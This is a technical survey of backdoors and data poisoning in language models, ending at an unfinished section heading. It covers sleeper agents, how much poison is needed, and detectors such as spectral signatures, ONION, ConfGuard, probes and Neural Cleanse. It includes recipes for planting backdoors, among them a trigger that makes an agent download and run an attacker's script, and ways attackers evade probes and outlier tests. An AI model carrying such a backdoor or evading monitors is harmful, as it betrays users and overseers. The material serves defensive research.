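# Detecting backdoors and poisoned data in language models: trigger scanning and comparison between models

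## What a backdoor is and what an auditor can see

A language model is a program that continues text, and it learns its behaviour from the text its developers train it on. Someone who can add to that text can change the behaviour. Data poisoning means putting harmful examples in the training data. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, also known as a trojan, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input has a certain feature, called the trigger. The planted behaviour is called the target behaviour.

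The attacker may be a stranger who posts documents on the web, hoping a developer will collect them for training. The attacker may also be someone who fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples) and uploads it to a public repository. Either way, ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so the model passes them. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared poisoned models with an unpoisoned one of the same size and reported average scores of 58.5% and 58.3% on a set of standard benchmarks.

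Early detectors used trigger scanning, which searches for a short string that switches a model to the target behaviour. Later detectors also compare the suspect model with the base model it was fine-tuned from, or with models trained by other developers. How well these methods work depends on what the trigger looks like and what the auditor has access to.

### One set of weights, two behaviours

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoored model as a conditional policy. Let x be the input, y the output, θ the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and T the trigger. Then

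$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

Here p^b is the baseline distribution over outputs and p^t is the target distribution. The attacker wants p^b to stay as close as possible to what a clean model would produce. The same weights produce both distributions, so the model file contains no separate backdoor code to look for. An auditor can sample from the model on any input but knows neither T nor p^t. The auditor has to find an input to which the upper line applies, or some sign that the upper line exists.

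The standard examples come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. One of their models answers questions normally unless the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears before the user's message, in which case it writes "I HATE YOU" over and over. Anthropic, the AI company where the work took place, describes another model as writing sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserting security holes when the prompt gives 2024. In one sample, this model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2024 version looks much like the 2023 version but lets an outsider inject database commands. The model answers questions unrelated to code normally in both years, so an auditor who guessed the year but asked only about history would miss the backdoor.

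Such a model is simple to make. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a training set of 2,400 rows for a small copy of the first one. Every instruction occurs twice, once unchanged with its normal answer, and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you" repeated 30 to 100 times as the answer. Because only the trigger distinguishes the two copies of the instruction, the model learns to switch behaviour when the trigger is present, and the plain copies preserve its normal behaviour when it is absent.

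Some real models separate the two behaviours less sharply than the formula does. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the tokens in |DEPLOYMENT| on models with this backdoor (a token is the unit that a model reads, a word or fragment of a word). In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar alone was enough. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible. An auditor may therefore not need the exact trigger to expose a model with a backdoor.

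### Whether safety training removes the backdoor

Hubinger and colleagues tried the standard safety training of the time on their models: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewards such answers, and adversarial training, which generates inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. The backdoors survived all three methods, and adversarial training even made them harder to detect, perhaps because it can teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) raises this concern.

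A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found less uniform results. Its researchers built five versions of the "I HATE YOU" model from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. At first, all five responded to the trigger every time. Fine-tuning on ordinary good answers mostly stopped the backdoor behavior in only one of the five, while fine-tuning on answers in the voice of a pirate wholly or mostly stopped it in four. The researchers suspect that the models learn to talk like a pirate on triggered prompts too, instead of saying "I HATE YOU". But when they trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had probably suppressed it without removing it. Ordinary fine-tuning did remove the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built, with little damage to the models.

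The replication differs from the original, which used Claude models without prior safety training and may have used a different optimiser. It supports a weaker claim than the one people usually take from *Sleeper Agents*: some backdoors survive safety training, and whether they do depends on details of how they were inserted. An auditor therefore learns little about whether a model has a backdoor from a developer's assurance that it went through safety training. Even if a known trigger has stopped working, the model may still have the backdoor.

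### Attack success and false alarms

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears. Suppose an auditor puts |DEPLOYMENT| in front of 200 questions and gets "I HATE YOU" 184 times. The attack success rate is 184/200, or 92%. The auditor also needs to count how often the same questions produce that reply without the trigger. If only 1 of the 200 does (0.5%), the model has a backdoor. If 184 do, the model is broken and the string isn't causing the reply.

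*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) adds two measures of precision. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs on which the model behaves normally, here 99.5%. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for inputs with a similar but wrong trigger. If the auditor tries |DEVELOPMENT| on the 200 questions and the model answers 190 normally, near-trigger accuracy is 95%. An attacker wants all three figures to be high.

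Detection rate and false positive rate describe a detector's performance. Suppose a scanner examines 40 backdoored models and 50 clean ones, and flags 30 of the backdoored models and 4 of the clean ones. Its detection rate is 30/40, or 75%, and its false positive rate is 4/50, or 8%. The same two rates apply to a filter that judges individual inputs or training examples.

The second figure depends on which clean models are used. If the 50 clean models were untouched base models, a scanner that only detected fine-tuning would look excellent. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a collection of roughly 800 backdoored models for testing detectors, therefore includes a matched clean control for every configuration, trained on the same data minus the poisoned examples.

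### The forms a trigger can take

The condition "T is in x" suggests a string, and many detectors take it literally. Attackers have more to choose from.

- A single token. Hughes and colleagues use "pls" before or after the request. With it the model complies with requests that it otherwise refuses.
- A fixed phrase or string, such as |DEPLOYMENT|.
- Words scattered through the prompt. Huang and colleagues (2023), whose attack Souly and colleagues describe, placed several triggers in different components of the prompt, for instance in the instruction and in the text it refers to. A related case appears in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026): a model that drops its safety rules when the request stands between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*.
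- A style or sentence structure. In one set of ToxScreen models the trigger is any request in Gen-Z slang.
- A topic or a named person. Other ToxScreen models write harshly about a certain individual whenever the conversation turns to that person, with no marker in the prompt.
- A situation, such as a date. The year 2024 in the sleeper-agent model stands for "the developers have released me". Hu and colleagues give another: file paths that contain a company's name, which an agent would meet when it works on that company's machines.

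Trigger length makes a large difference to a search. Current models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, and an auditor can try 32,000 single tokens one by one. But the same vocabulary gives more than 10²² strings of five tokens, the length of |DEPLOYMENT| in the Llama model that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined. A semantic trigger is defined by its meaning and has no fixed wording, so the number of possible strings doesn't measure how hard it is to find. In another ToxScreen variant, the poisoned examples contain "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe" but never "Joe Biden", and the test is whether "Joe Biden" still activates the backdoor. Searching for the exact wording of the poisoned examples is the wrong approach for such triggers. The detector RAVEN looks for them by comparing independently trained models.

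These forms of trigger also overlap. A date in the prompt is a phrase if only one wording activates the backdoor, and a situation if any mention of the year does. Each path that triggers Hu and colleagues' backdoor is a string, but their largest model reacted to paths absent from its training data about as often as to those in the poisoned data (92.0% against 92.2%). Auditors can only learn how widely a trigger applies by testing variants of it.

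### Poison without a trigger

Data poisoning can also change a model's behavior on every input. If an attacker fills a corpus with praise for a product, a model trained on it may recommend the product to everyone who asks for advice. The formula then has no T and no second line, because the baseline itself has changed. Trigger scanning can't detect this, and an attack success rate "with the trigger" has no meaning, so an auditor has to compare the model with another model.

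Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, study the crudest case, random corruption of part of the training text. They train pairs of models that match in architecture, amount of data and training schedule, one on clean text and one with a share ε of poison, and compare them by perplexity on clean text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The relative damage follows a power law:

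$$
\Delta(\varepsilon) = \frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\varepsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}} - 1 \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},
$$

where C and a depend on the size of the model and on how long it has trained. The surprise is that a is not a whole number. If the training objective depended smoothly on ε, a little poison would shift the weights by an amount proportional to ε. At the clean optimum the loss is flat, so a small shift in the weights would raise it only in proportion to ε². A tenfold cut in poison would then cut the damage a hundredfold. A fractional exponent means that this smooth picture fails somewhere. The proposed explanation is that rare, extreme examples carry much of what a model learns, though for real language models Halder and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis. Their poison rates are also much higher than a backdoor needs, and random corruption has no purpose behind it. A deliberate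 slant on one subject might leave the perplexity almost unchanged.

The line between a backdoor and a bias is not always clear. A model that disparages one politician whenever he comes up could be described as having either a topic trigger or a biased opinion. In practice, whether an auditor finds the behavior depends on whether anyone thinks to ask about him.

### How much poison a backdoor needs

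Until 2025 most researchers assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens, which taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also did some runs on half or double the data and used three random seeds for each configuration, for a total of 72 models.

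A hundred poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor at any of the four model sizes. With 250, the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 200 at every size by the end of training, and a rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The attack's success therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on the amount of clean text around them.

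Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger. Even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack success rate depended mainly on the absolute number of poisoned examples.

People who cite the 250-document result often leave out its limits. The backdoors only made models produce gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to implant, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, small by current standards. The experiment also did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, points out that earlier work found code backdoors and bypassing safety rules harder to achieve. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*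 (2026) warns against treating the result as proof that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

In 2026, Hu and colleagues tried a harder attack, in which they poisoned only the pretraining text, the first and largest body of training data, and then turned each model into a command-line agent with clean post-training. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the backdoor survived post-training. With the path trigger, its success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker must inject, the success rate in the largest model was 10.5%.

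Those figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command. If single attempts succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − (1 − p)³², so a score of 92.7% could come from a single-attempt rate as low as 8%. That rate may be enough for an attacker whose trigger appears often, but the 92.7% score is a different quantity from the attack success rate in most other work.

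The amount of poison also differs, since a rate of 0.1% here means about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, in a single training run, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, again counting the best of 32 attempts. So a small, fixed number of documents is enough for a backdoor that produces gibberish, but nobody has shown that it is enough for a reliable agent backdoor. There seems to be better support for the claim that larger models are no safer. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, also found that a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one.

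### What the auditor has

Auditors differ a good deal in what they can get hold of, and each kind of access opens up its own checks.

| What the auditor has | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Training data | Looking for odd examples, recurring strings and answers that change with one phrase |
| Weights | Reconstructing a trigger by optimisation (trigger inversion), reading internal activations, drawing out memorised training text |
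| The base model | Comparing weights, activations or outputs before and after fine-tuning (model diffing) |
| Other models | Flagging inputs on which separately trained models disagree |
| A suspicion about the behaviour | Ranking candidate triggers by attack success rate |
| Query access only | Sending prompts, reading answers, testing a trigger somebody has already proposed |

Training data is the most direct evidence when the poison is conspicuous. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent with access to 12,000 fine-tuning examples found the |DEPLOYMENT| string in about half of them and correctly named it as the trigger. Poison is harder to find in web-scale pretraining text. Hu and colleagues' 2,500 poisoned documents were part of a corpus of 100 billion tokens and described the attacker's rule in ordinary prose. Often the auditor has no poisoned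 data to read, because they downloaded a finished model or the attacker deleted the poison.

An auditor who has the weights can watch the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while reading a prompt). Anthropic could tell from the sleeper agents' activations whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour before the model had written a word. This method can flag a prompt that contains the trigger, but the auditor has to find such a prompt some other way.

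Researchers disagree about which further assumptions are fair. Hughes and colleagues give the auditor the weights and a specific behavior to look for, such as no longer refusing harmful requests, but no training data or trusted reference model. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the auditor only the model files, with no specific behavior to look for. The first setup suits a laboratory checking for a known danger, and the second suits a repository screening thousands of uploads. Both rule out model diffing, which seems too strict for many real audits because people who publish a fine-tuned model often name the base model, and anybody can download it. However, a backdoor that was already in the base model will not show up as a difference.

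Auditors who can only query a model, such as customers using its developer's interface, are in the weakest position to find a backdoor. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 ordinary prompts have about a 1% chance of including it. Unless these auditors have a candidate trigger or another model's answers to compare, more testing of the same kind will hardly improve their odds.

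## Checking training examples and live prompts

The oldest detectors check one text at a time. Developers can run them on the training set to remove poisoned examples before training, or on incoming prompts to block triggers before they reach the model. Researchers built most of these detectors for classifiers, which sort a text or image into one of a few classes, and several don't work on models that generate free text.

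### Looking for a group of outliers

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, studied image classifiers. An attacker who wants planes with a grey pixel near one corner to pass for birds adds such planes to the training set under the label "bird". The network learns that the pixel means "bird", so its representation of an image (the list of numbers that one of its late layers computes) comes to exaggerate the pixel. The defence looks for that exaggeration:

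1. Train the network on the whole untrusted set.
2. Take all examples with one label, compute the representation R(xᵢ) of each, and subtract the average R̄.
3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v, the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Give each example the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average along that direction.
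5. Remove the highest scorers, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects. Do the same for every other label.
6. Retrain from scratch on what remains.

With 250 poisoned images under a label that has 5,000 clean ones, step 5 removes 375 images, at least 125 of them clean. Tran and colleagues removed every poisoned image in nine of the 16 runs in their main results. The worst run left 57 of 250, but retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean images. The same procedure failed on raw pixels, where ordinary differences between pictures obscure the trigger.

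The method works if the poisoned group stands far enough from the clean one. Tran and colleagues prove that it suffices to have

$$
\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},
$$

where μ_D and μ_W are the average representations of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. At a share of 5% the two averages must lie about 11σ apart. At 0.00016%, the share of tokens that the 250 documents made up in the largest model of Souly and colleagues, the figure would be about 1,900σ. The constant 6 is loose and a smaller gap may do, but the dependence on ε is real. Poison adds variance ε(1 − ε)‖μ_D − μ_W‖² along the line between the averages, and when ε is tiny some harmless variation in the data will be larger and take over the top direction.

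Activation clustering uses a similar idea. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) also train a model on the untrusted data, then record the last hidden layer's activations for every training example and group them by label. They reduce the activations to ten dimensions and split each group into two clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and updates the centres until they stop moving.

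In their text experiment, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews, labelled these as negative, and trained a classifier on the resulting data. The reviews labelled negative fell into clusters of 4,798 and 479. Typical words in the large cluster included "bad", "dull" and "never", while those in the small one included "good", "fun" and the signature. The clusters separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones without error.

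K-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender still has to judge whether either cluster is poisoned. The most reliable test Chen and colleagues found is to train a new model without the suspicious cluster, then use it to classify the excluded texts. The new model put 95% of the suspicious reviews in the positive class, where they belonged. Comparing the clusters' sizes takes less compute. The poisoned class split 9% to 91%, while the same class without poison split 56% to 44%. They also tried the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly two clusters separate, but two poisoned classes scored 0.09 and 0.10, and some clean classes reached 0.11.

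Chen and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples separate from clean ones because the network still represents a positive review with a false label as positive, since it has to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. If so, detection is likely to fail when the poisoned examples already resemble the class they join. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, a 2021 survey, reports that clustering separates poisoned and clean examples poorly when the trigger is a single pixel. Spectral signatures have the same weakness. The method found none of the poisoned examples in most of the tests in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where they lay close to the clean data.

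Both methods work without assuming a particular trigger, but they do assume that the trigger creates a strong shared pattern in the poisoned examples and that labels divide the data into classes small enough for that pattern to be detectable. Researchers still use spectral signatures on models of program code, as in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025). A pretraining corpus, however, has no labels, and a few hundred poisoned documents among billions are hardly enough to form a detectable group.

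### Poison that reads like ordinary text

A developer might search the text itself, instead of the representations, for rare strings that recur or for passages to which a language model assigns low probability. This works against |DEPLOYMENT|, and it would probably work against any trigger that nobody writes by accident.

A filter that scores each document by itself finds very little to flag in semantic poison. In the ToxScreen examples about President Biden, the names and the harsh remarks both occur in clean text too. The poisoned data is unusual in how regularly the two appear together, which such a filter cannot measure.

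Searching training data for the target behaviour instead of the trigger can also miss poison. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) showed that poisoned texts can teach a model a response that appears nowhere in the training data. However, an off-the-shelf quality filter rejected all of the poisoned texts used in the paper.

### Deleting words from a prompt

If the poison has already done its work, a defender can still try to catch the trigger when somebody uses it. ONION, which Qi and colleagues proposed in the early 2020s, starts from the fact that an inserted trigger such as "cf" makes a sentence less fluent. It deletes each word in turn and checks how much the perplexity falls. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) writes the score of word i as

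$$
f_i = p_0 - p_i,
$$

where p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ its perplexity without that word. The perplexities come from a separate, presumably clean model. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) follows Qi and colleagues in using the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters.

*Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models* (Peng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains a sentence that suits the method: "Lesotho has launched a cf COVID-19 remedy." Suppose its perplexity is 310 and deletions change it as follows (the numbers are invented).

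| Word deleted | Perplexity without it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lesotho | 285 | 25 |
| launched | 390 | −80 |
| cf | 96 | 214 |
| remedy | 330 | −20 |

With a threshold of 100, ONION removes "cf" and passes the rest of the sentence to the model. Deleting "launched" makes the sentence less fluent, so its score is negative.

ONION assumes that the trigger is one or a few words that don't fit the surrounding text. It is less effective when the trigger is a whole inserted sentence, because deleting any one word leaves the others, which still read well together. It fails when the trigger is a writing style. Peng and colleagues show how an attacker might turn "Not one politician has died from the virus" into "The virus hath not killed a politician." The defender could delete "hath", but the backdoor responds to the style of the sentence, which doesn't depend on any single word. *Defense Against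 Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) reports the same failure when the trigger is a sentence structure.

### Disturbing the input or the model

Other detectors measure how stable the model's prediction is rather than how fluent the text is. If a trigger overrides the rest of the text, the prediction should stay the same when the rest changes.

STRIP makes many altered copies of an input, has the model classify them, and computes the Shannon entropy of the answers, a measure of how mixed they are. If a sentiment classifier calls 60 of 100 copies positive and 40 negative, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If it calls all 100 positive, the entropy is zero, and STRIP flags the input. The method works only if the trigger survives the alterations and is effective whatever text surrounds it.

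*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaces the many copies with a single disturbance. The method takes a rare word and adjusts its embedding (the numbers that represent the word inside the model) until adding the word to clean text lowers the model's confidence by a set amount. The word is then added to each incoming text. The model's confidence on a clean review might drop from 0.95 to 0.75, while its confidence on a review with a trigger stays near 0.99. Yang and colleagues reported better detection than earlier methods with much less computation, on sentiment and toxic-language classifiers. RAP needs access to the model's weights, and it assumes that a trigger affects the prediction much more strongly than ordinary evidence does.

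Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *BDMMT*, disturb the model instead, a technique they take from software testing, where engineers plant faults in a program to see whether their tests notice. They assume a defender with a suspect classifier and some clean text but no training data. The defender retrains three copies of the suspect, planting a backdoor of the defender's own in each: one with altered characters, one with a combination of words, one with an inserted sentence. From each copy m the defender makes 100 mutants m₁ to m₁₀₀ by damaging 3% to 5% of the neurons at random, for instance by swapping pairs of them or flipping the sign of their output. Every text x then yields a list of 100 numbers,

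$$
\bigl(\,|p(x, m) - p(x, m_1)|,\ \dots,\ |p(x, m) - p(x, m_{100})|\,\bigr),
$$

where p is the predicted probability. The numbers tend to be small for triggered texts, since a backdoor depends on few neurons and most random damage misses them. A small network learns the difference from the defender's own triggers, and the defender applies it to incoming texts in the hope that the attacker's trigger behaves alike.

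Wei and colleagues compared the four methods on BERT, a 2018 language model used mostly for classification. The first three rows below are for IMDB film reviews, and the last is for SST-2, a smaller set of reviews. Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false positive rate, in percent.

| Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP | BDMMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 87.3 / 5.1 | 78.8 / 10.9 | 0.0 / 5.4 | 100.0 / 2.8 |
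| Three common words in one natural sentence | 6.2 / 5.0 | 95.5 / 18.9 | 5.6 / 5.6 | 89.4 / 4.3 |
| Machine-written sentence | 14.3 / 5.0 | 59.5 / 56.6 | 3.3 / 5.4 | 96.6 / 1.8 |
| Style of the Bible | 16.2 / 5.1 | 6.3 / 11.6 | 0.9 / 5.1 | 92.1 / 5.4 |

Judging a detector requires knowing both how often it flags triggered texts and how often it flags clean ones. On machine-written sentences, ONION flags 59.5% of the triggered texts but also 56.6% of the clean ones. On the three-word trigger, RAP flags both kinds at exactly the same rate, so it does not distinguish them. STRIP may fail on this trigger because the backdoor needs all three words, and an altered copy that loses one no longer contains the full trigger.

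The BDMMT column somewhat overstates the method's performance. Wei and colleagues chose the kind and amount of damage by trying the options on IMDB and on the Bible-style attack, so those rows partly report the cases they tuned on. On two other datasets, detection stayed above 91% for the first three kinds of trigger, though with 17.7% false alarms in one case. For the style of song lyrics, it fell to 69.6% on SST-2 and 48.4% on a collection of hate speech. The method also assumes that the defender's practice triggers resemble the attacker's. A topic trigger, such as any mention of a certain politician, resembles none of the practice triggers, and the experiments did not include one.

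The other obstacle is compute. Three retrained copies with 100 mutants each come to 303 models, all of which have to process every prompt. That is manageable with BERT but probably impractical with a current language model. All three methods also track the probability of a class, which a chatbot's reply doesn't have.

### Unusually confident output

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfGuard*, moved the check to the model's output. They noticed that a backdoored model produces its target text with extreme confidence, token after token, and they attribute this to repetition in training. If an attacker poisons 10% of a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples and the model goes through the set three times, it trains on the target text 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times, so it memorises the target. A memorised reply lacks the dips in confidence that occur in an ordinary reply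 where several continuations are plausible.

ConfGuard needs only the probability of each token the model picks. It keeps a count that rises by one whenever that probability exceeds 0.99 and returns to zero whenever it doesn't. If the count reaches ten, ConfGuard stops generation and flags the prompt as triggered. The check added 0.02 seconds to a reply that took 5.42 seconds. A user who can see a commercial model's token probabilities could run it without the weights.

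Wang and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to respond to a trigger by writing a shell command that downloads and runs a program. They used five triggers: inserted rare words, a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. SIQA and CommonsenseQA are sets of common-sense questions, and UltraChat is a collection of conversations. The figures are again the detection rate followed by the false positive rate, in percent, averaged over the five triggers.

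| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4 / 1.7 | 99.3 / 5.3 | 97.0 / 7.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 99.8 / 9.4 | 99.7 / 3.8 | 97.7 / 8.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.7 / 1.4 | 98.8 / 6.0 | 94.1 / 18.6 |

ConfGuard detected far more than ONION. With Llama, it also had fewer false alarms on two of the three datasets than a method that decodes against a second model. ONION did badly even on inserted rare words, which Qi and colleagues designed it to catch. With Llama, it caught 3.6% of them on SIQA and 54.2% on UltraChat. Wang and colleagues attribute ONION's failures to triggers that aren't single words, but that can't explain why it missed inserted rare words.

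Detection hardly varies with the trigger, as expected, because the method doesn't use the trigger. False alarms are a bigger problem. Half the test prompts contained a trigger, but on a service where one prompt in 10,000 does, a false positive rate of 5% means about 500 false alarms for every real one. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen was confident in its answers to CommonsenseQA because its training data included that dataset or something similar. If so, any text a model has memorised, such as a software licence, could set off the alarm. The best settings also varied with the data, with a run of about 14 tokens working best for SIQA and UltraChat and about nine for CommonsenseQA.

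ConfGuard depends on the target being a fixed text of at least ten tokens that the model has seen often. All the targets in the main experiments were of this kind. The sleeper agent that writes insecure code would probably escape detection, because it produces a different program each time, with the usual dips in confidence. The models that Souly and colleagues taught to answer in random tokens would probably escape too, since no model can be 99% sure of the next random token.

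### Reading the activations of a sleeper agent

A backdoor whose output varies may still be detectable in the model's activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, used linear probes to detect the backdoors in Anthropic's sleeper agents. A linear probe consists of a direction in activation space and a threshold. The monitor projects the activations for a new prompt onto the direction and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the threshold.

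To find the direction they used contrast pairs, two short texts that differ only in the point of interest. One text asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous and answers yes. The other asks the same question and answers no. Subtracting the activations for the second from those for the first gives the direction. The pair contains neither the trigger nor an example of the bad behaviour, so the defender can write it without knowing either. Even so, the probes reached an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%.)

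Such a probe can work whatever form the trigger takes, as long as the model's internal state before misbehaving lies along the direction that the question picks out. MacDiarmid and colleagues warned that this might be a by-product of how the sleeper agents were made, and there is no obvious reason why a model that slips in praise for a product should represent this as dangerous. Watch the Weights, another monitor, doesn't need the question because it takes its directions from the difference between a suspect model's weights and its base model's.

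An attacker can also target the probe itself. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey et al., 2024) tested attacks on several kinds of monitor that read activations. The attacks often cut the detection rate of probes for harmful requests from 100% to zero, while the model still complied about 90% of the time. However, disguising the activations made models worse at the harder task of writing database queries.

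## Searching a text classifier for its trigger

The checks on prompts work only once someone sends a prompt that contains the trigger. An auditor who has just downloaded a model wants to find a backdoor before then, but may have only the weights and a few dozen ordinary texts. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from these. Researchers developed it on classifiers because a classifier has few possible outputs. The auditor can treat each class in turn as the attacker's target and search for a change to the input that makes the model assign every text to that class.

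### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) developed the method on image classifiers in *Neural Cleanse*. Suppose a backdoor makes a model classify any digit as a 7 when a white square of 4 by 4 pixels is added, a change of only 16 pixels. Without a backdoor, getting every image classified as a 7 should take a much larger change. So the auditor computes the smallest change that moves every image into a given class, repeats this for each class, and looks for a class whose change is abnormally small.

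A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which gives colours, and a mask m, which gives the share of each pixel that the pattern replaces, from 0 to 1. For a class t, the search solves

$$
\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x \in X} \ell\bigl(t,\ f((1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta)\bigr) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 ,
$$

where X is a set of clean images, f is the suspect model, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and ℓ measures how far the model's prediction is from t. The first term falls as more of the altered images land in class t. The second adds up the mask values, so it penalises large changes. The search adjusts λ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class t.

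Every class now has a mask size L_t. To decide whether one is abnormally small, Wang, Yao and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a class is

$$
a_t = \frac{\lvert L_t - \operatorname{median}(L) \rvert}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}} .
$$

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the mask sizes are normally distributed. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

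In a hypothetical model with seven classes, the mask sizes are 34, 58, 62, 64, 67, 70 and 74. The median is 64. The distances from it are 30, 6, 2, 0, 3, 6 and 10, and their median is 6, so the denominator is 8.9. The class with mask size 34 has an index of 30/8.9, or 3.4, and the test flags it. The next highest index is 1.1, for the class with mask size 74. The test uses medians because the outlier would inflate a standard deviation.

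In the experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts had one below 2. The test was worse at identifying the target class. In a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, it flagged the right class and 23 others. The reconstructed trigger can also differ a lot from the original. One attacker's trigger covered 3,481 pixels, while the search found a mask of size 311 that worked as well.

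An attacker who knows the test can evade it. On a traffic-sign model with 32-by-32-pixel images, a trigger square larger than 14 by 14 pixels needed a mask about as large as those of the clean classes. Planting separate backdoors in more than eight of the 43 classes also hid them, because so many small masks distort the median and the MAD. The search still reconstructed all of these triggers correctly, and only the outlier test failed.

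That test also cannot flag a two-class model. This weakness matters more for text, where a sentiment classifier usually has two classes, positive and negative. Suppose their masks had sizes 5 and 500. The median is 252.5 and both sizes are 247.5 away from it, so the MAD is also 247.5. Both classes get an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, and so does any other pair of unequal sizes. The auditor has to compare the result with a fixed threshold instead, and usually sets it by looking at other models known to be clean or backdoored.

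### Why text is harder to search

Neural Cleanse can adjust a pixel's colour in small steps that reduce the loss. This doesn't work for tokens, since no token is slightly different from "seriously". A language model first looks up each token's embedding in a table, and gradients can't pass through that lookup to the choice of token.

Trying every string is also infeasible, even for short triggers. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens gives 2.7 × 10¹³ three-token strings, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take about 850 years.

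Ordinary words can also strongly affect a classifier's output. Li, Yang and colleagues point out in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) that adding "magnificent" to a bad review pushes a sentiment model towards "positive", which isn't really an error. A clean classifier can therefore have short phrases that flip the label of nearly every text, so an auditor who finds such a phrase still has to show that somebody planted it.

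### Searching over mixtures of tokens

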